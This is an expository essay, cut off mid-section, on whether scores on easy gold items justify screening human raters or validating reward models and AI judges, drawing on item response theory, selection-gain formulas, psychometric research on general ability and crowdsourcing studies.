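# Screening human raters and validating AI judges on easy questions

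## Two inferences from easy questions

Developers of large language models rely on judgements of quality, such as which of two answers is better or whether a program works, to train and test their models. Paid workers, called raters, annotators or labellers, make some of these judgements, and other models make the rest. Developers need a reason to trust either kind of judge, and often that reason is a good score on easy questions, whose answers they already have.

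DataAnnotation, a company that recruits people to work on AI training data, advertises an engineering assessment of about an hour in which applicants find correctness bugs, reason about complexity and write clean code. It then matches people to paid tasks. Now suppose a laboratory has trained a model to score programs. It tests the model on pairs in which one program passes a set of test cases and the other fails, finds that the model almost always scores the working program higher, and starts using the scores on programs that nobody has checked. The company and the laboratory both reason from questions they can check to questions they cannot. But the company only has to conclude that the people it keeps are better than the people it turns away, whereas the laboratory has to conclude that its model is good enough, so the two inferences need different premises.

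### Raters and gold items

A gold item is a question with a known answer, used to test the rater. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes two ways of using gold items. An employer can put them in a qualification test and admit only some of the people who take it, or can mix them in with the ordinary questions, where workers are not supposed to recognise them. Screening means choosing some candidates from a pool by their scores on easy items.

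The tests vary in content. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences among chatbot responses, used items in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, a request for a school science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a cruise. The project removed more than 350 annotators who failed several quality or performance checks. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) required annotators to get seven of ten background questions right before they could judge videos explaining a research paper. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. They showed software engineers eight pairs of programs, asked which program in each pair had, for example, more comments or greater computational complexity,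 and accepted only people who got all eight right.

The engineers who passed then said which of two working programs they preferred, a question with no right answer. Many rating jobs fall between the screening questions and this one, because they have a right answer but finding it takes a lot of work. A hard item, in the strict sense, is a question that the available raters often get wrong and whose answer nobody can check easily. A rater who can count comments may or may not be able to spot a subtle security flaw in a long program, and screening is of interest mainly for what it implies about tasks like finding the flaw.

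Published accounts of AI training say little about why a given test should identify good raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, notes that Meta gave Llama 2's annotators a multi-step assessment, but that readers cannot tell whether the people who supplied preference comparisons took it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often leave the justification for such choices partial, implicit or unstated. The argument for screening therefore has to be partly reconstructed.

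### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model is trained to score outputs, and its scores help to train another model or select among that model's outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The test measured, among other things, how often candidates agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. The contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred output.

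The reward model is a language model altered so that it produces a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. Training treats the difference between two such numbers as a prediction about the rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of two points predicts that the rater will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The language model under training (the "policy") then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score higher. This last stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model extends the judgement of about 40 people to outputs that none of them has seen.

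Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters left out of training, while the training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Both figures measure agreement between judgements. An earlier OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), warned that a good fit to the raters does not show that the ratings capture what the developers care about.

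In its simplest form, an AI judge doesn't need the separate training stage. It is a language model that a developer asks to grade one output or compare two, often with the same instructions a human rater would get. Such judges are used to rank models, and according to *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), they can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which reduces the need for human annotation. The usual justification for replacing a human rater with a judge is that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) traces this result to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two early evaluations of chat models.

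How much agreement is enough varies from project to project. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) had three graduate students label 50 items for each of two tasks, then accepted two Gemini models as substitutes based on a statistical test of whether a model could replace a member of the group. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with the majority vote of human annotators and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.48. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Expert annotators reached only 0.724 with each other, so the paper put the judge at 67% of the human level and called it a practical proxy. A later check with GPT-5.5 gave 0.591. Both projects could justify using their models by comparing them directly with people on the task itself. Validation, in the sense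 used here, goes further because it infers from a model's score on easy labelled items that its judgements can be relied on in general.

### Three senses of "easy"

People call a question easy because its answer takes little effort to check, because people rarely get it wrong, or because a particular model rarely does. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to.

How easily an answer can be checked depends on the tester's resources. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to verify. Programming problems are also easy to check if they come with test cases. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) used a collection of 10,000 problems with 131,836 test cases, so a computer could discard every solution that failed. Gold items must above all be easy to check, so an "easy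 item" is a question whose correct answer the testers can establish reliably and with little effort.

Whether people miss a question depends on who they are and the conditions they work under. *QuALITY* (2021), a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, has a hard subset of questions that most annotators got wrong under a tight time limit. Without that limit, the majority vote of three new annotators was right on 89.1% of a sample from the subset.

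Models can still get a question wrong when it is easy in both of these respects. In February 2026 a question spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly every time. In the paper's own test of seven open-weight models, six favoured walking under all six phrasings. The researchers also wrote other everyday questions in which some object has to be at the destination, and 14 models averaged 61.5% on them. Human raters chose the right action 96.5% of the time on a different, broader set of hidden-constraint questions, though that figure is optimistic because the same ratings decided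 which questions entered the set. Results also vary by model. One of the seven open-weight models chose driving, and Claude Opus 4.6 made practically no errors of this kind on the broader set.

Testers sometimes use one kind of ease as a guide to another, as when they test people with questions that are easy for a model. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold item should have the same format as the ordinary items and an answer that is certain. To find such items in human preference data, they pick the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and they suggest that human experts then filter the selection. In most of six datasets, the reward model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on the most confident tenth of pairs. The method works as long as the model's confidence goes with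 a clear answer.

### The success curve

Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics that many standardised tests use, gives an exact form to the idea that people get fewer hard questions right. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the item's difficulty and a the slope. Ability and difficulty lie on one scale, and only the gap between them counts. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty of the item has an even chance. With a slope of 1, someone two points above the item succeeds about 88% of the time and someone two points below it about 12%. The slope governs how quickly the probability changes: at 2 the same figures become 98% and 2%, while at 0 everyone has an even chance on everything. If we hold the test-taker fixed and let the difficulty rise, the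 formula traces an S-shaped fall from near-certain success to near-certain failure. That is the test-taker's success curve. (Multiple-choice questions need an extra term, since a guesser gets some of them right. With two options the curve levels off at one half.)

The reward model described above uses the same logistic function, with the quality gap between two outputs in place of ease, since outputs of nearly equal quality are hard to rank. Liu and colleagues add a slope to that formula to represent the rater's commitment, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone fully engaged. In item response theory, the slope more commonly describes the item and measures how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Both uses will matter, since a person can fail from a lack of ability or effort.

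Statisticians estimate θ and b together from a table of right and wrong answers, so an item's b is its difficulty for the population that produced the table. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares AI models with children, scores the children with the Rasch model, the simplest version, in which every slope is set to 1. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fits the same model to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets. A question with a low b among children may still have a high b among language models.

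### The screening argument

We can now state the case for screening as an argument with three premises.

1. Among people, those who score higher on easy items tend to score higher on hard items of the same kind.
2. The candidates resemble the people among whom that relation holds.
3. The candidates work on the hard items in the same way as they worked on the easy ones.

Therefore the candidates whom the test selects will, on average, do better on the hard items than those whom it rejects.

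The success curve illustrates the first premise. If two people have abilities of 2 and 1, and both have a slope of 1, they succeed about 95% and 88% of the time on an item of difficulty −1, and about 27% and 12% of the time on an item of difficulty 3. The stronger person does better at every difficulty, so even a small lead on easy items is evidence about performance on hard ones. This depends on the common slope. If people's curves fall at different rates, they can cross, and then the person who does better on easy items does worse on hard ones.

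The second premise, about the pool, may fail because a relation measured among engineers with computer science degrees may not hold among applicants who have practised for the test. The third may fail because a person might look up the answers to a qualification test, so the instructions for judging the research videos told annotators to answer the screening questions from their own knowledge alone. A person might also take care only over questions that look like tests. The *Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* mentions that workers can pool what they know to identify gold items and then pay more attention to them.

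### The validation argument

The case for trusting a reward model or an AI judge on the strength of its easy items also has three premises.

1. The model scores well on easy labelled items.
2. A known relation ties a model's accuracy on easy items to its accuracy on hard ones.
3. The conditions of use resemble the conditions of the test.

Therefore the model's judgements on hard items are accurate enough to rely on.

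The first premise is a measurement. A laboratory can make it as precise as it likes by adding items, but the labels must be correct. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference data often have no true labels, in which case the score measures agreement with whoever did the labelling.

The second premise has to supply a number, or at least a lower bound. Suppose a model gets about 95% of items of difficulty −1 right. If its success curve has a slope of 1, the formula predicts a score of about 27% on items of difficulty 3. If the slope is one half, the prediction is about 73%. The easy score alone can't distinguish these cases, so the slope, or some other fact that serves the same purpose, has to come from elsewhere.

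The third premise concerns the outputs the model will judge in use. In InstructGPT, the policy keeps changing in response to the reward model's scores, so the outputs the reward model judges late in training may differ from those the raters compared. Ouyang and colleagues penalised the policy for moving too far from the starting model, to limit over-optimisation against the reward model. An AI judge may face a different change. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) observes that human annotators may struggle to assess long or highly complex AI outputs, and developers would particularly like to have a judge for these outputs.

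## Choosing the better candidate and certifying one as good enough

An employer who screens raters draws only a relative conclusion, which ranks the candidates, while a laboratory that validates a model draws an absolute conclusion about the model's accuracy, such as "at least 80% of these judgements will be correct".

Suppose three candidates score 99%, 97% and 95% on easy items. Their accuracies on hard items might be 80%, 70% and 60%, or 40%, 30% and 20%. The correlation between easy and hard scores is perfect in both cases, and the employer picks the same person. But in the second case that person gets most of the hard items wrong. Even a perfect correlation across candidates therefore can't establish how accurate any of them is on hard items.

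Educational testers face the same problem. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treats the meaning of a test score as the conclusion of an argument, and asks testers to write out the argument's assumptions and find evidence for the doubtful ones. His example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. If calculus requires algebra and the test measures the algebra it requires, students with low scores are likely to struggle in calculus. To conclude that a student who passed is ready for calculus, the college must also assume that the pass mark is in the right place. The evidence for that has to come from how students with different scores do in calculus.

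Ranking candidates takes less evidence than measuring how good each one is, because anything that affects all the candidates equally drops out of the comparison. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) study leaderboards for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In their statistical model, a task that is equally difficult for every system doesn't change the ranking, but a task that suits some systems better than others can. Estimating a system's absolute performance requires allowing for both effects.

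*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses a 2019 project that rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models classify images better, but that claims about error rates need more caution. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) reports a similar pattern for language tasks, where the choice of test data affected rankings less than it affected absolute performance.

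### The expected gain from selection

To work out what screening is worth, let z be a candidate's score on the easy items, measured in standard deviations above the average of the pool. Let μ be the pool's average accuracy on hard items, σ the standard deviation of that accuracy, and r the correlation between easy scores and hard accuracy. If both follow a normal distribution jointly, the expected hard accuracy of a candidate with score z is

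E(hard accuracy | z) = μ + r · σ · z

With r = 1, a candidate who is one standard deviation above average on the easy items is also one standard deviation above average on the hard ones. With r = 0, the easy score carries no information. Now average the formula over the candidates the employer keeps. Their mean z is the selection intensity, i, so their expected accuracy is μ + r·i·σ. A random draw from the pool would give μ, and the difference between the two is

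expected gain = r × i × σ

The intensity depends on the fraction of candidates the employer keeps. For normally distributed scores, it equals the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff divided by that fraction. Keeping the top half gives an intensity of 0.80, the top fifth 1.40 and the top hundredth 2.67.

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, use the same product for hiring, with the value of a worker's output in place of accuracy. They point out that only r is a property of the test. The standard deviation depends on the job and the applicants, and the intensity depends on how many applicants the employer can turn away. They say employers usually hire between 30% and 70% of applicants, which corresponds to intensities between about 1.16 and 0.50.

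In an invented pool of raters, accuracy on hard items averages 58%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Hard-item accuracy has a correlation of 0.4 with scores on the easy test, and the employer keeps the top fifth of scorers. The expected gain is 0.4 × 1.40 × 8, or about 4.5 points, so the selected raters average about 62.5%, while the rejected ones average about 57%. The selected raters are better, but they still get about three in eight hard items wrong. Keeping only the top hundredth would raise the average to about 66.5%. Even if the test correlated perfectly with hard-item accuracy, keeping the top fifth would raise the average to only about 69%.

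The formula for the gain doesn't include the average of 58%, so an employer who has never measured that average can still expect the screen to help, as long as r is positive. The employer needs the size of r only to decide whether the gain justifies the cost. But the figure of 62.5% does depend on the average, and someone has to grade a sample of the pool's answers to hard items to find the average.

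A longer easy test can increase the gain, because luck strongly affects scores on a short test and weakens the correlation r. Adding items stops helping once the scores are nearly free of luck, and r then depends on how far the easy and hard items draw on the same abilities. If the items are so easy that everyone gets full marks, the test can't separate the candidates.

### Predicting one model's accuracy

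The laboratory has a single model and needs its level. Imagine two models, A and B, that both answer 95% of easy items correctly. The items call for open answers, so guessing contributes almost nothing. The hard items lie four steps further up a scale of difficulty, and each step lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by a fixed amount. (For a probability p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the S-shaped success curve becomes a straight line on this scale.)

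A probability of 95% corresponds to log-odds of 2.94. Model A loses 0.3 a step, which leaves 1.74 after four steps, or an accuracy of about 85%. Model B loses 0.9 a step and ends at −0.66, or about 34%.

| Steps above the easy items | Model A (0.3 a step) | Model B (0.9 a step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 93% | 89% |
| 2 | 91% | 76% |
| 3 | 89% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 34% |

The laboratory could test the models on more easy items. With 1,000 items, the 95% accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Given that margin, model A's accuracy on the hard items should lie between about 82% and 89%, and model B's between about 29% and 42%. With 100,000 easy items, the ranges shrink to about a point each, around 85% and 34%. The laboratory still can't tell which prediction applies to its model, because the easy items give no information about the slope.

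Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this kind of difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every green emerald examined before the date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds not examined by then. Reynolds argues that a benchmark score likewise fits several descriptions of what a model can do, and that adding questions written to the same narrow rule may not distinguish between them. In our example, the competing descriptions are a shallow slope and a steep slope.

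Kane distinguishes generalizing from the questions on a test to other questions like them from extrapolating to performance that may differ in important ways. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that are sufficient for generalization: the test data must be independent of the model, each item must be an independent draw from the same distribution, and there must be enough items. A laboratory that meets these conditions may conclude that its model will get about 95% of further easy items right. A conclusion about hard items requires extrapolation, which a larger sample of easy items doesn't support. Reynolds quotes Kane's warning in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that strong evidence for one part of an argument doesn't compensate for weakness in another.

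Adding easy items is still tempting because it takes little effort. Kane's 1990 paper repeats a similar explanation for why researchers have paid so much more attention to the reliability of tests than to their validity: reliability depends on test data alone.

The laboratory would have to label harder items to learn about the slope. A hundred items two steps up would usually be enough to tell the models apart, since A should get about 91 right and B about 76. These items cost more to label than the easy ones, and the prediction for the last two steps still depends on the log-odds continuing to fall linearly.

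Relative conclusions can also run into limits that more items won't remove. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 scores that AI judges gave to the outputs of other models. When a single judge does all the scoring, some of the differences between systems reflect that judge's particular leanings. The reliability of the comparison (the share of variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems) therefore approaches a ceiling as the number of items grows:

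ceiling = σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_system×judge)

The second term in the denominator is the variance due to judges favouring different systems. Using six current judges and questions from MT-Bench, Anand estimated a ceiling of 0.798, just under the 0.8 researchers conventionally ask for. The ceiling rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers instead of scoring one at a time, although they then tended to favour whichever answer came first.

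Statistics of this kind do not measure a judge's accuracy, though they are easily mistaken for it. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Its marks had a standard reliability coefficient of 0.52, which sounds poor, but the correct marks for the same answers also gave 0.52. In simulations where the judge's error rate was fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Zhu could tell how often the judge was right only by comparing its marks with the correct ones.

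That comparison also shows that a judge can rank answers well and still score them too high. The judge's totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, but were on average nearly half a point too high out of ten. The judge credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and almost never failed to credit one that was there. This leniency matters little for picking the best answers, but some answers that should fail would meet a fixed pass mark.

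### Which conclusion a decision needs

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and may keep the one with the best score on labelled comparisons. This is screening applied to neural networks, and it requires only that checkpoints with better scores on easy questions tend to have better accuracy on hard ones. If ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of one point in hard accuracy and r is again 0.4, choosing the top scorer gives a selection intensity of about 1.54 and an expected gain of about 0.6 points. The gain is small, but it takes almost no extra work when the scores already exist.

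The developer makes a different inference if they then cite the winning checkpoint's score as a reason to let it judge unsupervised. This is validation, and it requires knowing how accurate the checkpoint is on hard items. The winning score also tends to overstate the checkpoint's accuracy on easy items, because luck helps decide which checkpoint scores highest. Testing the winner on a fresh set of easy items would remove this bias, but it still wouldn't measure accuracy on hard ones.

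Similarly, declaring one human rater qualified to work alone is validation. Suppose a rater from the invented pool has an easy score 1.4 standard deviations above average. Her expected accuracy on hard items is about 62.5%, but hard accuracy among raters with the same easy score varies with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − r²), or about 7.3 points. She has about a 4% chance of qualifying if the job requires 75% accuracy, and about an 85% chance if it requires 55%. The employer has good reason to prefer her to a random applicant in either case, but has good reason to let her work alone only if 55% is enough. We can calculate these chances because we assumed we know the average and spread of hard accuracy in her pool.

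An employer who sets a fixed pass mark may be choosing the better candidates or certifying that each one is good enough. *The linear utility model for optimal selection*, by Mellenbergh and van der Linden, gives methods for setting cutoffs both when the number of places is limited (quota-restricted selection) and when it isn't (quota-free selection). The programming test that accepted only engineers who answered all eight questions correctly is quota-free and looks like certification, but an employer may use such a test only to raise the average quality of a group whose work experts will review. The same pass mark needs much stronger support if nobody will review that work.

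The idea of judging a test by the decision it serves owes much to Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who introduced decision theory into psychological testing in the 1950s. It also applies to leaderboards. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging a leaderboard for AI agents by how well its rankings correlate with the agents' rankings on new cases. That is a good criterion for a company that has decided to use an agent and wants the best one, but a company that may decide to use none also needs to know how often the best one fails. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing benchmark scores from existing ones. Among pairs of models whose scores differed by at least five points, its predictions put 92.1% in the right order. This likewise helps a buyer choose between two models but doesn't establish that either is adequate.

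Replacing human raters with an AI judge is a harder case because the candidates come from different populations. Even if the judge only has to be better than the people, a correlation measured among people doesn't show how a person compares with a model. Model B gets 95% of easy items right and 34% of hard ones. A rater who gets 90% of the same easy items right could still get 62% of the hard ones right, so choosing by easy score could pick the worse judge.

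### Copies and relatives of one model

The correlation, the spread and the intensity all describe a particular pool of candidates. When an employer hires people, the pool is everyone who applied. Schmidt and Hunter therefore adjust correlations measured among existing employees, who differ less in their test scores than applicants do. When the candidates are models, the developer has to decide what the pool is.

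Exact copies of a model have the same accuracy on hard items if they run under the same conditions, so σ and the gain are both zero whatever the test. Schmidt and Hunter make the same point about an imaginary workforce in which everyone performs equally well. Copies can still get different scores, because many models generate text partly at random. As a check, Anand generated extra sets of answers from twelve systems without changing any settings. The true difference between these duplicates was zero, so one could score higher than another only by chance.

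Checkpoints from a single training run tend to have similar scores, as do versions of a model trained further on different data, so there is less to gain from choosing among them. Suppose the correlation between easy and hard accuracy is 0.8 across a wide range of models, and a developer is choosing within a family whose easy scores spread only a quarter as widely. If the family follows the same trend, with the same scatter around it, the correlation within it is about 0.32. Hard accuracy also varies less within the family, so for a given selection intensity the expected gain falls to a quarter of its value across the wider range.

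In Anand's data, real differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four question sets when the comparison included just ten current frontier models.

The trend may also differ within a model family. Forty checkpoints from four families could show a strong correlation because one family is better at everything, even if scores on easy questions predict nothing among the ten checkpoints in each family. A developer choosing among its own checkpoints needs the correlation within the family. Forty related models also provide less evidence than forty independent ones. Anand found that AI judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each used the rating scale, so a large panel may contain fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

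Evaluators also choose whether a candidate is a complete agent or only the model inside it. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Hardy and colleagues found that leaderboards ranked fixed model-scaffold combinations with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but the models alone with only 0.15 to 0.84. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have added at most about 0.10 to the reliability for models, because the leaderboards had tried each model with too few scaffolds. A company buying a complete agent can therefore trust these rankings more than a developer who plans to put one of the models into a different scaffold.

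Certifying a single model doesn't require a pool of candidates, though data on other models can help. If a developer knew how accurate many earlier models were on easy and hard questions, it could predict a new model's accuracy on hard questions from its accuracy on easy ones, as we did for the rater, provided the new model came from the same population. Whether this works depends on the correlation between easy and hard accuracy measured across models. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from the model's own answers, and the relevant population is the set of items it will face.

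An employer has to certify each rater separately, whereas a certificate for a model covers every copy that runs under the same conditions. A model therefore needs less testing per copy, but a mistake does more harm. Reynolds notes that organisations can build copies of one component into many applications, so an unsupported inference about it can lead to the same failure in all of them.

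## Why easy questions tell us something about people

Screening improves a group of raters only if r, the correlation between scores on easy questions and accuracy on hard ones, is positive. The oldest evidence that r is usually positive comes from intelligence testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. For example, people who know more words than average also tend to be better than average at arithmetic. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, recount that Spearman later attributed the pattern to general intelligence, or g, a stable trait that can't be observed directly but affects every test score.

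In 1993 John Carroll used more than 460 datasets to arrange human abilities in three layers, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones above them and general ability at the top. General ability typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people on any one test. Two tests that share only general ability would therefore correlate at 0.4 to 0.5. Applicants for a single job tend to be more alike than people in general, so their scores on the two tests usually correlate less strongly.

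### Common causes and networks

Spearman thought the scores correlate because they have a common cause. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate this idea with mediocre thermometers, whose readings rise and fall together because they all respond to temperature. Their main criticism is that psychologists still don't agree, after a century of research, on what the common cause of the scores is.

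Van der Maas and other researchers had proposed a different explanation in 2006. In their model, which they call mutualism, abilities help each other grow as a child develops. Each ability x grows towards a limit K of its own, which depends on genes and environment, and the other abilities give it a push. With only two abilities and a push of strength c, the first grows at the rate

dx₁/dt = a·x₁·(1 − x₁/K₁) + a·c·x₁·x₂/K₁

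where a sets the speed. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂, and the second ability likewise settles at x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁. Solving the two equations gives

x₁ = (K₁ + c·K₂) / (1 − c²) and x₂ = (K₂ + c·K₁) / (1 − c²)

so each adult ability depends partly on the other's limit. Even if the two limits are uncorrelated and equally variable, the abilities have a correlation of 2c/(1 + c²), which is 0.38 for a push of 0.2. A common cause that accounted for 38% of the variance in each ability would produce the same figure.

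The match also holds for more than two abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a network in which every push is equally strong implies exactly the same covariances as a single factor that affects every ability equally, so we can't tell from the correlations alone which is right. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* cites van Bork and colleagues' blunter claim that data with a positive manifold will always support a general factor, whether or not one exists.

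Studies of development also support the network reading, at least as part of the explanation. According to *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, researchers have found that growth in one mathematical skill improves another, and that vocabulary and reasoning about visual patterns help each other. Gignac objects that g is already stable at the age of three, when abilities have had little time to influence each other, though van der Maas and Kan dispute his premise. An older theory holds that any two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same basic processes. Van der Maas and colleagues think all of these mechanisms may contribute.

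The dispute matters little to an employer, even when applicants have practised for the test. If skills share a common cause, practising the questions raises scores without changing that cause. If skills form a network, practice might also improve related skills, but this transfer is often weak, so the test overrates these applicants in either case.

The correlations are also about differences between people, which we can explain without knowing how anyone's mind works. For example, we might learn that hours of training account for much of the difference between good and bad chess players and still not know how a player picks a move.

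### Prerequisites, schooling and care

Easy questions are especially informative when the hard skill depends on the easy one. A rater who can't follow a loop in a program won't find the mistake in the loop's exit condition. Suppose 80% of applicants can follow loops and 30% of those can find the mistake. Then 24% of all applicants can find it, compared with 30% of those who pass a test on loops and none of those who fail. If easy scores are informative for this reason, failing is strong evidence that a person can't do the hard task, but passing is only weak evidence that they can.

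Schools also teach easy and hard material together. Someone who can explain what a pointer is has probably taken a programming course, which probably covered memory errors too. So scores on easy questions should predict scores on hard ones much better within a subject than across subjects.

A careful person who reads the instructions in full for one job will probably do so for the next, even if the subject is different. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a study in which more conscientious crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) gave more accurate answers. But a careful person can still lack the knowledge a question requires.

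### How well gold items predict other answers

A worker's earlier answers are a good guide to later answers of the same kind. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied about nine million pieces of work from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks. In one job, people wrote questions and answers about photographs, and other workers voted on whether these were right. For people who completed at least 200 tasks, accuracy on the first five predicted accuracy on the last tenth with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Predicting the overall average of 87.8% for everyone gave an error of 6.9 points. Five tasks was a substantial amount of work, though, because it meant writing 70 questions and answers. The later tasks were also no harder than the early ones, so the result is evidence that people are consistent on similar work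 but doesn't show how they would do on harder work.

Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, came closer to testing the screening argument. Their two jobs for MTurk workers both used photographs of cattle. In the easy job, workers said whether fetal membranes were visible behind a cow. In the hard one, they said whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, which of four descriptions fitted the picture. Some workers first had to pass a test of easy items (eight right out of ten) or hard items (five out of seven). Three people labelled each photograph, and the researchers combined their answers.

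| Job | No test | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.3% | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| Hard | 64.5% | 71.7% | 76.1% |

Screening with the easy test raised accuracy on the hard job by about seven points, but the workers who passed still got more than a quarter of the hard photographs wrong. Screening with the hard test raised accuracy more on both jobs, which made the researchers suspect that the tests partly measured diligence. Workers with MTurk's own quality badge, which doesn't depend on any particular task, reached 94.4% on the easy job but only 52.8% on the hard one, well below the unscreened workers. Each screened group had between 16 and 26 people, so a few unusually good or bad workers could explain some of these differences.

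The correlations other researchers have reported tend to be small. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), crowd workers took a qualification test and then answered questions to locate faults in software. Their test scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.13 with the number of those questions they got right. Leaving ties aside, this means that in about 56 or 57 of every 100 pairs of workers, the one with the higher test score also did better on the job. For normally distributed scores, this corresponds to an r of about 0.2. If accuracy on hard questions has a standard deviation of 8 points in the pool, keeping the top half of scorers would then raise average accuracy on those questions by about 1.3 points. Even so, the test predicted performance better than the workers' professions did.

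The link can be equally weak among professionals. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, studied 447 people who read mammograms for the British breast screening programme and take an annual test on set cases. They sorted the readers into four groups by how many cancers they found in practice and how many women they recalled for further checks. Readers who did well on both counts had higher test scores than readers who did badly on both. But the statistics they report imply that the grouping accounts for only about 4% of the variance in test scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. This may be partly because few of the women have cancer, so luck affects how many cases a reader finds.

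A test of general reasoning may not help identify accurate raters. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) describes an experiment in which crowd workers judged whether politicians' statements were true. They also took the cognitive reflection test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Giving more weight to people who did well on the puzzles didn't bring the crowd's verdicts noticeably closer to those of professional fact-checkers.

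Some results that seem to support screening don't compare the work of people who passed the test with the work of people who failed it. *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) reports that 346 people took a qualification test and 145 of them passed and did the job. The researchers later blocked only one of the 145, based on gold items hidden among the ordinary ones. The other 201 people never did the job, so nobody knows how well they would have done it, and the low number of blocked workers doesn't show that the test removed poor ones.

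*Needle in a Haystack* (2022) finds that a few workers who had passed a series of tests agreed with each other more than experts did about the quality of summaries. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.443 for the four who passed at the highest level and finished the job. But this agreement doesn't show that their ratings were correct, because raters who make the same mistakes also agree with each other.

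### Carelessness and lack of knowledge

An employer can use easy items to find people who aren't paying attention or people who don't know enough, and easy items are much better at the first. Liu and colleagues describe a simple model in which a rater is fully engaged with some probability e and otherwise picks one of two answers at random. If an engaged rater gets an item right with probability p, then

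P(correct) = e·p + (1 − e)/2

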